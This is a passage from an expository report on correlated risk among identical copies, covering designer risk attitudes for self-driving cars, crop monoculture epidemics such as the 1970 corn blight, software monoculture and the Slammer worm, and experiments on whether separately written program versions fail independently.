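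In her second example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks many drivers would still stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. A car that acts for its owner should therefore be able to make the cautious choice.

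A designer has to consider every occasion on which the cars will face this choice. Over 100,000 independent occasions, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is about 0.7 percent. In the rescue example, a hundred independent missions to the second accident would almost certainly save more people than a hundred to the first. The chance of saving fewer is about 1 in 2,300, the same as the colleague's chance of losing money. Thoma concludes that a designer who chooses for all the copies should make each of them neutral about risk.

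She does not claim that designers should always have the final say. If people can reasonably disagree about risk, a company that imposes one attitude on all its customers takes a decision away from them. Owners may also feel responsible for what their cars do. But a designer who respects every owner's caution knowingly accepts more deaths overall. One compromise would be to let owners choose their own risk settings. This would also make the copies less alike, which can help when they share a risk. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) presents a model in which a population facing aggregate risk grows fastest when its members differ in risk aversion.

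Thoma explicitly assumes that the risks are independent, and her argument for risk neutrality depends on it. If one shared cause decides the outcome of all hundred rescue missions, the designer faces the same choice as a single centre, with the numbers of lives multiplied by a hundred. She can save 100 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 300. Someone who thinks a single centre may reasonably choose the certain rescue has no reason to deny the designer the same choice. The gamble still has the higher expected value, but it is no longer almost certain to save more people in total. The correlation changes nothing for the user, because the odds at any one centre are the same.

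The same can happen without any shared event, as it did with the good and poor address-reading programs. Suppose the centres' program estimates a 50 percent chance of success, but its designers think the true chance is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent. A hundred separate missions will then save either about 60 people or about 240, so there is an even chance of doing worse than the safe choice.

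In the driving example, correlation makes the worst case far worse, though an improvement is still almost certain. Suppose the 0.1 percent is the chance that the cars' shared software misjudges the speed of approaching traffic so badly that every lane change ends in a crash. The expected number of deaths over 100,000 lane changes is still 200, with a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that 200,000 people do. A designer who looked only at the probability of a better total would accept this, which is the mistake Samuelson illustrated with his million-dollar bet. If the situations arose one by one over several years, the first crashes would expose the flaw in time for the designer to correct it, but she would get no such warning if a shared trigger produced them all at once.

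How cautious the designer should be about such a gamble depends on what she owes the people it affects. Snowden (2015), in a paper on whether risk-averse donors should split their gifts among several charities, argues that risk aversion is unjustified when someone acts purely for the good of others. On this view, the designer should minimize expected deaths and can treat separate and shared risks alike, as long as every death counts equally. Buchak, by contrast, argues that people who do not know the risk attitudes of those they choose for should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The designer could then let the cars take many small separate risks, but should be much more reluctant to let them all depend on the same estimate of speed.

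## Crop epidemics and the case against software monoculture

Farmers practise *monoculture* when they sow a field or a whole region with nearly identical plants. Computer-security researchers borrowed the word for networks in which nearly every machine runs the same software. They worry more about deliberate attacks than about accidents like the CrowdStrike crash, and their argument relies on an analogy with crop disease.

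Potatoes usually grow from pieces of other potatoes, so every plant of a variety is a genetic copy of the rest. In 1845 *Phytophthora infestans*, a fungus-like organism that rots the plants, reached Ireland, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. The Irish grew several varieties, but the poorest families depended heavily on one, the Lumper. The same blight ruined potatoes across much of Europe, but far more people starved in Ireland, largely because so many had little else to eat. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, calls the famine perhaps the most famous monoculture disaster, though he wrongly says the Irish planted only one variety.

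### A part shared by nearly every kind of corn

The American corn epidemic of 1970 is more like the failure of a copied program, because seed companies had spread the vulnerable part through the crop to save money. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two lines of corn together and lets one pollinate the other. Workers used to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off the seed-bearing plants by hand so that these plants could not pollinate themselves. From the early 1960s, companies avoided this labour by using plants with *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm*, which produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a seed inherits it from the mother plant, so the farmers' hybrid corn had the Texas type too. In *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account from soon after the epidemic, Bauer estimates that 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in 1970 had this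 cytoplasm.

When breeders introduced this cytoplasm, they did not know that it made plants vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had seldom done much damage in the United States. Then a new strain of the fungus, race T, appeared that was especially destructive to plants with Texas cytoplasm. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the strain's discovery to 1961 in the Philippines and its arrival in the Corn Belt to 1969.

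The danger was easy to miss because farmers could choose among many hybrids, which differed in most of their genes. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the plant scientist Art Hooker warned in the spring of 1970 that these hybrids shared the same cytoplasm. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) recounts that researchers in Wisconsin had already seen cytoplasm affect resistance to another disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted lines of corn that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and the plants with Texas cytoplasm caught the disease while the others resisted it.

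Race T spread through the southeastern states between February and June 1970. Moist winds then carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Bauer estimates that the blight, together with drought in some areas, cut the harvest by about 700 million bushels from a forecast of 4.8 billion, or just under 15 percent. Bruns also gives 15 percent, at a cost of $1 billion, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives 16. AgWeb's figure of 25 percent is much higher. It may fit the worst-hit states better than the country as a whole, since a map of county yields in Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) shows heavy losses in the southeast but normal or good harvests in the north and west.

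The loss was much smaller than the vulnerable share of the crop because an epidemic also needs the right weather. Bauer lists three conditions: a susceptible plant, a fungus that can attack it, and warm, damp weather. If any one had been missing, the disease would not have spread widely. In 1971 the fungus returned, and by late August about 55 percent of the Corn Belt's corn had slight or mild infections. But a cool, dry spell from mid-July limited the disease, farmers planted somewhat more resistant seed than expected, and the harvest set a record. Judged by that harvest alone, Texas cytoplasm could have seemed safe.

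Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people* reports one estimate that the 1970 epidemic destroyed more calories than the Irish famine. Nobody starved, because Americans had plenty of other food and fed much of their corn to animals.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* disputes the usual story that breeders and seed companies made a terrible mistake, and describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful advance. That seems fair to the breeders who adopted the cytoplasm without knowing its weakness. It is less convincing as a defence of putting one source of sterility into nearly the whole crop, because breeders and seed companies could have seen, even without foreseeing race T, that any disease that exploited the shared cytoplasm could strike almost every farm. But a single company that went back to pulling tassels by hand would have paid the full cost of the labour and barely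 reduced the national risk.

### Two kinds of rice in one field

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) describes a large field experiment in Yunnan Province, China, that tested whether mixing rice varieties reduces disease. Farmers planted mixed varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999. The main disease there is rice blast, which is caused by a fungus. The farmers interplanted glutinous rice, which is valuable but susceptible to blast, with hybrid rice that resists it. The researchers also kept control plots with one variety each.

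Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94 percent less severe in the mixed fields than in the control plots, and their yield was 89 percent greater. ECHO, an agricultural development organization, notes that the farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the experiment.

Mixing can reduce disease by much more than the share of resistant plants because infections multiply. Suppose each infection in a field of susceptible rice causes *R* new ones, and the spores land at random. If only a share *s* of the plants is susceptible, each infection causes about *sR* new ones. After *k* rounds, an outbreak that began with one infection produces

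$$(sR)^k$$

new infections. With *R* = 4 and five rounds in a season, a pure field has 1,024 infections in the last round. If half the plants are resistant, it has 32. The mixed field has half as many susceptible plants but only about 3 percent as many infections. If *sR* is below 1, the outbreak dies out by itself.

Other things may have helped in Yunnan. The glutinous plants were taller than the hybrids, so they may have caught more light in the mixed fields, and some of the extra yield may have had nothing to do with disease. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that each kind of rice had its own specialized strains of blast, which did poorly on the other kind.

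The 89 percent gain is for the glutinous rice only. The hybrid rice was already resistant, so it had less to gain. The control plots, however, stood in townships where all the other rice was mixed, so they probably received fewer spores than they would have in a region of pure fields. That would make the experiment understate the benefit of mixing. The method also depends on local conditions, since Yunnan's farmers harvested by hand and could easily separate the two kinds of grain. Some other combinations of varieties did not control the disease.

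Japanese breeders developed a set of nearly identical lines of Koshihikari, a popular rice, that taste the same but differ in their resistance to blast. Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*, report that farmers in Niigata Prefecture planted a mixture of these lines on 94,000 hectares in 2005. Researchers monitor which strains of blast are spreading and change the proportions of the lines in the seed mixture.

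### Finding a flaw once and using it everywhere

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, applied the comparison with biology to computer security. They acknowledged that identical machines behave consistently and that their software is easier to distribute, debug and maintain. But an attack written for one machine will probably work on thousands of others with the same software. If attackers had to design every break-in for a particular machine, only sites with very valuable information would be worth attacking, and those sites could afford stronger defences. Forrest and colleagues proposed making copies of a program differ automatically, by randomizing details that users never notice.

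In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied this argument to Microsoft. By a figure they cite, Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002, so most of the world's personal computers were open to the same attacks at the same time. They called for diversification as well as spare machines, because spares do not help if one attack can reach them all.

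The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or a critical industry. It also recommended that Microsoft publish the technical details competitors needed to make compatible programs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, published the report but said its seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer said that because of the report, he lost his job at a security company that did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in his dismissal, according to *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004).

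An infection inside a company can often spread from one machine to the next. If each of *y* machines has an independent probability *x* of catching an infection from outside, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-x)^y$$

Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005) calculates that a company with 5,000 machines has an even chance of at least one infection when the risk to each machine is only about 1 in 7,200. If every machine has the same flaw, one infection may be enough to take down the company. If the company instead runs two different systems on 2,500 machines each, the chance of an infection is about the same, but the infection can reach only half the machines.

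Popular software is at greater risk because attackers choose their targets, unlike spores, which are carried by the wind. Suppose an attack on one operating system costs $100,000 to develop and earns $1 from each machine it infects, and there are a million machines. If they all run the same system, the attacker makes a profit of $900,000. With two equally popular systems, attacking both still makes a profit of $800,000. With 20, each attack would earn only $50,000, less than it cost to develop. Diversity can therefore deter attackers, but only if the machines are divided among many more systems than a 50 percent limit on each system's share would require.

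In *Re*, a mailing list reply from August 2003, the security consultant Crispin Cowan (2003) argued that using different systems works well against random faults. But he argued that an intelligent attacker can defeat two systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, and the defender has to spend about twice as much to run them.

### A risk that each buyer leaves to the others

The internet as a whole would benefit from more software diversity, but each buyer has good reasons to choose the popular product, such as the ease of getting support for it. *Risks of Monoculture*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, describes this situation as a "tragedy of the (security) commons". Economists call a decision's effect on people who had no part in it an *externality*.

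In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies all use the same operating system. Each year, the chance of a successful attack on an operating system is 10 percent multiplied by the share of companies that use it, and an attack costs each user $1 million. Every company therefore expects to lose $100,000 a year. A company that switched to another system would avoid nearly all of that loss, but training and awkward file conversions would cost it $150,000 a year, so it would do better to stay.

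But switching would also make the popular system a slightly less attractive target, lowering the chance of an attack on it from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. That would save each of the other 999 companies $100 a year, or $99,900 altogether. Switching would save all the companies combined about $199,800 and cost $150,000, but the company stays because half of the savings would go to others.

The example leaves out an externality that works in the other direction. A popular system is useful partly because so many others use it, so a company that leaves makes it slightly less useful to those that remain. If each of the 999 remaining companies lost $60 a year in convenience, the total loss would be about $60,000, and switching would no longer be worthwhile even for the group. Determining how much variety is best therefore requires estimating whether the others gain more in safety than they lose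 in convenience when a company leaves, not just showing that an externality exists.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000, and a smaller edition of it, through a flaw called a *buffer overflow*. The database set aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but did not check that the data fitted. A message that was too long overwrote neighbouring memory, and an attacker could write it so that the computer treated the excess as instructions.

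Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed what happened from traffic records:

1. An infected machine picked internet addresses at random and sent each one a single message of 404 bytes, which contained the whole worm.
2. If the address belonged to a machine with the flaw, the message took it over. The worm did not have to wait for a reply, so it could send messages as fast as the machine's connection allowed.
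3. The new machine started doing the same. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds.
4. After about three minutes the worm was sending 55 million messages a second, and it slowed down only because it had clogged the networks it used.

The Slammer worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses, a minimum because errors in the worm's random-number generator hid some machines from their monitors. Code Red, a worm from 2001, infected more machines, over 359,000, but the number of infections took about 37 minutes to double.

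Slammer was not designed to damage the machines it infected, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same researchers, adds that it disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's messages, which eased the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

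In this report's terms, Slammer and the AT&T outage were both cascades through copies with a common failure set. Slammer differed in that someone had looked for a demand in that failure set and designed it to make each failing copy pass it on.

### Patches, poor code and the cost of variety

In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, the software developer Mike Gunderloy objected that computers are not potatoes. Once blight reaches a potato field, the farmer can only hope to have another crop to eat, whereas programmers start work on a fix as soon as a worm appears. Slammer is a poor example of this advantage, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the worm appeared. Geer and colleagues pointed out that many home users did not know how to install patches, and that operators of critical systems were reluctant to install them without long testing. Microsoft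 had issued 39 patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. But the Slammer patch did protect everyone who had installed it, and one patch worked for all of them, which is an advantage of running the same program everywhere.

Gunderloy also doubted that market share explained the worms. Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's web server, and programs such as BIND and sendmail, which handle internet names and email, were even more widespread. He had not seen comparable worms attack them, and concluded that Microsoft had written worse code and made more enemies. The Morris worm of 1988, one of the first to spread across the internet, had in fact used a flaw in sendmail, but his objection still has some force. The number of machines at risk depends on both the number of copies and the number of exploitable flaws in them, so a popular program can be safer than an obscure one if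 it is written more carefully.

Geer and colleagues agreed that bad code made the problem worse. They estimated that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors'. They calculated this by squaring the ratio between the programs' sizes, on the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of a program's length, rather than by counting flaws. The monoculture argument applies no matter who makes the software, and Geer told InternetNews in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that a network made up entirely of Linux machines would be just as bad.

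The strongest evidence that having few users does not protect a program came in 2004 from Witty, a worm that attacked security products. CAIDA, a research centre that monitors internet traffic, estimated that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable. After the earlier Slammer worm, Moore and colleagues had already calculated that an equally fast worm could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour.

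David Aucsmith of Microsoft objected mainly on grounds of cost. In his exchange with Geer, *Monoculture* (2003), he argued that companies standardize to spend less on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that each additional system would need its own versions of a company's in-house programs. He pointed out that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. Gunderloy added that security staff are scarce and would protect eight web servers and five databases less well than one of each.

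These are good reasons for one organization to standardize, but Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned with whole industries and governments. If each airline flew a single type of aircraft but different airlines chose different types, a defect in one type would ground only some airlines. Similarly, each company could use one operating system that its staff knew well, without most companies using the same one. Such variety between organizations would not protect a government department that is critical in its own right. In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) judges the risk manageable for most organizations but not for national-security agencies, which he says should buy communications software from more than one supplier. He cites a study that found Microsoft had about 85 percent of the US government's market for office software. He discloses that his consulting firm has had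 clients with an interest in such purchases.

Machines also need common standards to exchange messages. Variety can protect against flaws in one company's implementation of a standard, but *Risks of Monoculture* notes that it cannot protect against an attack on the standard itself, because every program that follows the standard correctly is vulnerable. The remedy that Geer and colleagues proposed, different programs with published, common interfaces, depends on this distinction.

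Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, cited Slammer against Geer in a public debate in 2004. The worm had infected far less than 1 percent of the computers online but still slowed the whole network. By Fisher's account, Charney argued from this that diversity would work only with millions of operating systems instead of two. His point is sound for congestion, which affected machines whatever they ran, but it doesn't apply to damage inside the infected machines. If Slammer had erased their data, users of other databases would have kept theirs.

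### Attacks that uniformity helps to prevent

Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, still thought monocultures dangerous when he returned to the subject some years later, but he found three flaws in the original argument. First, machines with the same operating system are less alike than potatoes of the same variety, because their firewalls, settings and patches differ. The Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, the argument understated the cost of diversity. Third, it overstated how much diversity anyone could get, since two operating systems offer far less variety than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America.

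The Storm figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Storm spread largely through emails that people had to open. Slammer spread without any user action and infected over 90 percent of the machines that had the flaw it exploited. In both cases, though, patches and firewalls had already protected many machines running the same software.

Schneier also argued that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so adding a second system can make it less secure. Whether it does depends on what counts as a failure. With two systems, an attacker is more likely to get in somewhere but less likely to reach every machine. A company protecting secrets may prefer a single system, since one break-in could be enough to steal them, while a telephone operator that has to keep its network running may prefer two.

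The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (no relation to Schneier's spelling or his views) reached a similar conclusion by sorting attacks into types. They had organized a workshop in October 2007 for the US Air Force, which was about to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, gives the results:

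| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of having identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Helps the defender, because experts can set up one configuration carefully |
| Technology attack | Flaws in the software itself | Helps the attacker, because every machine has the same flaw |
| Trust attack | Machines that trust one another too much | Helps the defender, because the attacker has fewer kinds of machine to choose an entry point from |

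They advised going ahead with the standard desktop and defending it against technology attacks by automatically varying details of each copy. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) likewise calls this combination a very sensible defence. The advice depends on how common each type of attack is. The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common but had no data to confirm it. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easier ones stopped working.

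Identical machines can even help to protect one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of a program share the work of watching for attacks, so that each does only a little, and that a copy that detects an attack warn the rest. This works only if the warning spreads faster than the attack, and against a worm like Slammer the copies would have had a couple of minutes at most to spread it.

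### From fields to networks

The 1970 corn epidemic shows that counting brands can miss a shared flaw, because many different hybrids had the same cytoplasm. Similarly, two software products from competing companies may contain the same database or open-source code.

The result from Yunnan is much harder to apply to software. Mixing protected even the susceptible rice, because each infection had time to cause only a few others before the season ended. A machine infected with Slammer infected about seven more every minute at first. At that rate, it could infect about 420 if it stayed connected for an hour. By the formula for the rice field, the worm would have died out by itself only if vulnerable machines had been about 420 times as rare, with fewer than 180 on the whole internet. Halving their number would only have lengthened the worm's doubling time from 8.5 seconds to about 17. Against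 such a fast worm, diversity protects machines that run other software but does almost nothing for the vulnerable ones. It should do more against slower attacks, where people have time to repair machines between infections.

Specialization also seems to limit attackers less than it limits a fungus. A strain of blast that does well on one kind of rice tends to do poorly on another, but a programmer can put several attacks into one worm. Nimda, a 2001 worm, could use any of five separate flaws. Mixing two kinds of software may therefore protect less than mixing two kinds of rice, even if both attacks need the same amount of work.

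Software's clearest advantage is in recovery, since a patch can reach millions of machines in a day, while corn farmers had to wait for the next season's seed. Even so, the corn epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies could return to resistant corn because the ordinary cytoplasm still existed and they knew how to produce seed with it. A company whose only program has a serious flaw may have no such fallback unless it has kept an older or separately written one working.

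## Does separately written software fail separately?

A second program protects against a flaw in the first only if the two do not fail on the same demands. The earlier calculation for a postal service with ten programs assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of that assumption, in which 27 people each wrote their own version of the same program without consulting one another.

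### Two uses for a second version

A postal service with two versions of its address-reading program could run each version in 500 of its 1,000 centres, or run both in every centre and have both read every letter. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the second arrangement in the late 1970s under the name *N-version programming*.

Splitting the centres between two versions changes how many stop at once but not the average number that stop. Running both versions at every centre can lower the average too, because if one takes over whenever the other crashes, a centre stops only when both crash. If each version has an independent 1 percent chance of crashing in a year, a given centre stops on average once in 10,000 years, and the expected number of stopped centres falls from 10 a year to 0.1. But since every centre runs the same pair, a demand that crashes both versions still stops the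 whole network.

Versions that run side by side also need a rule for disagreements. Two versions are enough if the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson give the example of the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ too much, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A system that must keep working needs at least three versions and a majority vote.

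Voting is harder when a question has several right answers. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives the example of a railway control system that can safely stop either of two trains and let the other pass. The versions have to agree on which train to stop, so their designers must specify points at which the programs compare intermediate results, which makes the programs more alike. Splitting avoids this difficulty because each centre follows its own program.

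### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. It produces 241 yes-or-no results for each input. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if the program crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had already run several million test cases.

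The students received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years of operation.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 tests, or just under 1 percent. If version *i* fails with probability $p_i$ and the versions are independent, the chance that at least two fail on a test is

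$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j)$$

The second term is the chance that none fails, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this formula predicts about 126 joint failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than predicted. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. A program can recognize such points by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

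Programs that share a mistake can still fail on different tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer in borderline cases after rounding. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. Finding the same error in two programs is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

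### What voting gained anyway

No real system would have failed as often as the 1,255 joint failures suggest, because a test counted if any two of the 27 programs failed together. Those programs form 351 pairs, while a system with three versions has only three. The figure is still often cited as proof that N-version programming does not work.

In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated how reliable the 27 programs would have been if combined in threes by majority vote. The average single program failed on about 700 tests in a million and the average trio would have failed on about 37, so voting made failure about 19 times less likely. Part of that gain came from outvoting the worst program, and the improvement is elevenfold when that program is excluded. These are averages over all possible trios, and Littlewood and colleagues note in their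 later review that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) studied pairs of programs, one from each university, in a system that fails only when both programs fail. The average pair was 64 times more reliable than the average single program, but 30 times less reliable than it would have been if the two programs failed independently.

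The pairs also varied widely around the average. In 72 of the 162 pairs, at least one program never failed. In another 54, both programs failed, but never on the same test. The remaining 36 pairs produced all the joint failures. For a safety system that must never fail in its lifetime, this distribution matters more than the average. About 78 percent of the single programs failed at least once in the million tests, while 22 percent of the pairs failed together at least once.

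### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. They argued that its student programmers had written small programs from a six-page specification without a disciplined method, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They also reported that a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found few identical faults among six versions of an automatic landing program.

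Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. In their own experiment, some of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated. The Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, so in their view the six versions had practically the same design. They also cited a later experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs. Kelly took part in that experiment, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

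The reply is convincing on independence. The objection to using students is fairer, though it is unclear whether using them made coincident failures more or less likely. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but those they did make could be just as similar. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program written by a student with none.

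The critics had a stronger case that a better method could increase the gain from voting. In the NASA-led experiment, the average trio of programs failed only four times less often than the average single program. In a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, which had stricter rules for clarifying the specification and more testing, the average trio failed 13 times less often, according to Bishop. The two experiments used different problems, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. They did not rule out using several versions, though it would not have been their first choice for making software safer.

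### Why isolated teams fail on the same demands

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985. Their model starts with all the programs a team might write for a given job, each with some probability of being written. The *difficulty* of a demand *x*, written $\theta(x)$, is the chance that a program drawn at random from this population fails on *x*. The chance that a random program fails on a random demand is the average difficulty, $E[\theta]$.

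Suppose two teams work in complete isolation. For any particular demand, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The chance that both fail on a random demand is the average of this square:

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across demands, which is positive unless every demand is equally difficult. Programs written by isolated teams therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

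Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented program that faces only five possible demands:

| Demand | Probability of the demand | Difficulty | Contribution to one program's failures | Contribution to joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
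| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

Two copies of one program always fail together, so both fail with probability 0.0058. Two separately written versions both fail with probability 0.0037, so using a second version reduces joint failures by only about a third. An engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would square 0.0058 and predict 0.0000336, which is about 110 times too low.

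The second version has a 0.58 percent chance of failing on the next demand. If the first version fails on that demand, the second's chance of failing rises to 64 percent, because the demand is probably a hard one. Unlike a stoppage in the example of the good and poor programs, this failure is evidence about the demand, so it also raises the estimated chance that programs sharing no code will fail on it.

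The example overstates the problem because it allows only four possible programs, and two teams have a 30 percent chance of writing the same one. Nobody can measure the difficulty of real demands without a large collection of separately written programs, so the model explains why joint failures should be expected but can't be used to predict how many will occur.

*Error masking* can make programs more likely to fail on some inputs than others, even if people find those inputs no harder to handle. Bishop and a colleague found this effect in reactor-protection programs. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. If it calculates one condition wrongly, the error affects the alarm only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. Two versions with unrelated errors will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. The missile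 problem has many conditions combined in this way, and Bishop estimates that masking could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. He suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case for masking.

### Teams that find different things hard

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work in different ways. If method A produces difficulty $\theta_A$ and method B produces $\theta_B$, the chance that one program of each kind both fail is

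$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to produce programs that fail on the same demands, and negative if each method does well on the demands where the other does badly. When it is negative, the pair is more reliable than it would be if the two programs failed independently.

For example, suppose 1 percent of letters have smudged postcodes and another 1 percent have unusual handwriting. Half the programs written with method A fail on smudged postcodes, half of those written with method B fail on unusual handwriting, and there are no other failures. Programs written with either method fail on an average of 0.5 percent of letters. Two programs written with method A both fail on an average of 0.25 percent of letters, but a program written with method A and one written with method B never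 fail on the same letter.

Bishop reports a real instance from the reactor project, in which two programs each had a fault in a similar function, but one could only give a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong together. Nobody had planned this, and planning it is hard. Using different programming languages seems to do little to prevent common faults, and all the versions usually start from the same specification. In the reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three versions, and every fault that remained when they compared the programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements.

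Requiring two teams to use different methods can still make sense when nobody knows which method is better. Popov and colleagues compare this with letting each team choose its own. Suppose method A has a 10 percent chance of producing a faulty program and method B a 30 percent chance, and teams left to choose pick each method half the time. The chance that both programs are faulty is then 4 percent if the teams choose freely (0.2 × 0.2) and 3 percent if one team must use each method (0.1 × 0.3). When the methods are equally popular, requiring one of each never makes two faulty programs more likely than free choice does, whatever the two probabilities are. A manager who knew that A was better could have both teams use it and reduce the chance to 1 percent.

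### One good version or several

A manager with a fixed budget has to ask whether the money for a second version would be better spent testing the first. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that the computer scientist Lui Sha studied this question in 2001 and concluded that one carefully made program is almost always better than three that vote. The software engineer Les Hatton had concluded the opposite in 1997. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini summarize his argument, a vote among three ordinary programs brings a larger improvement over a single program than the best development methods do, even though the three do not fail independently. Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs became more reliable.

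Littlewood and colleagues tested Hatton's prediction by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data one by one, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting first fell from 19 times to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92. That seems to support Hatton, though by then the average trio was failing on less than one test in a million, so the ratio rests on very few failures. Data from the NASA-led experiment showed the opposite pattern. Voting made failure only about twice as rare under the test conditions where single programs were most reliable, but 12 or 64 times as rare under some harsher conditions. Hatton's rule may hold for some projects, but developers can't assume in advance that it will hold for theirs.

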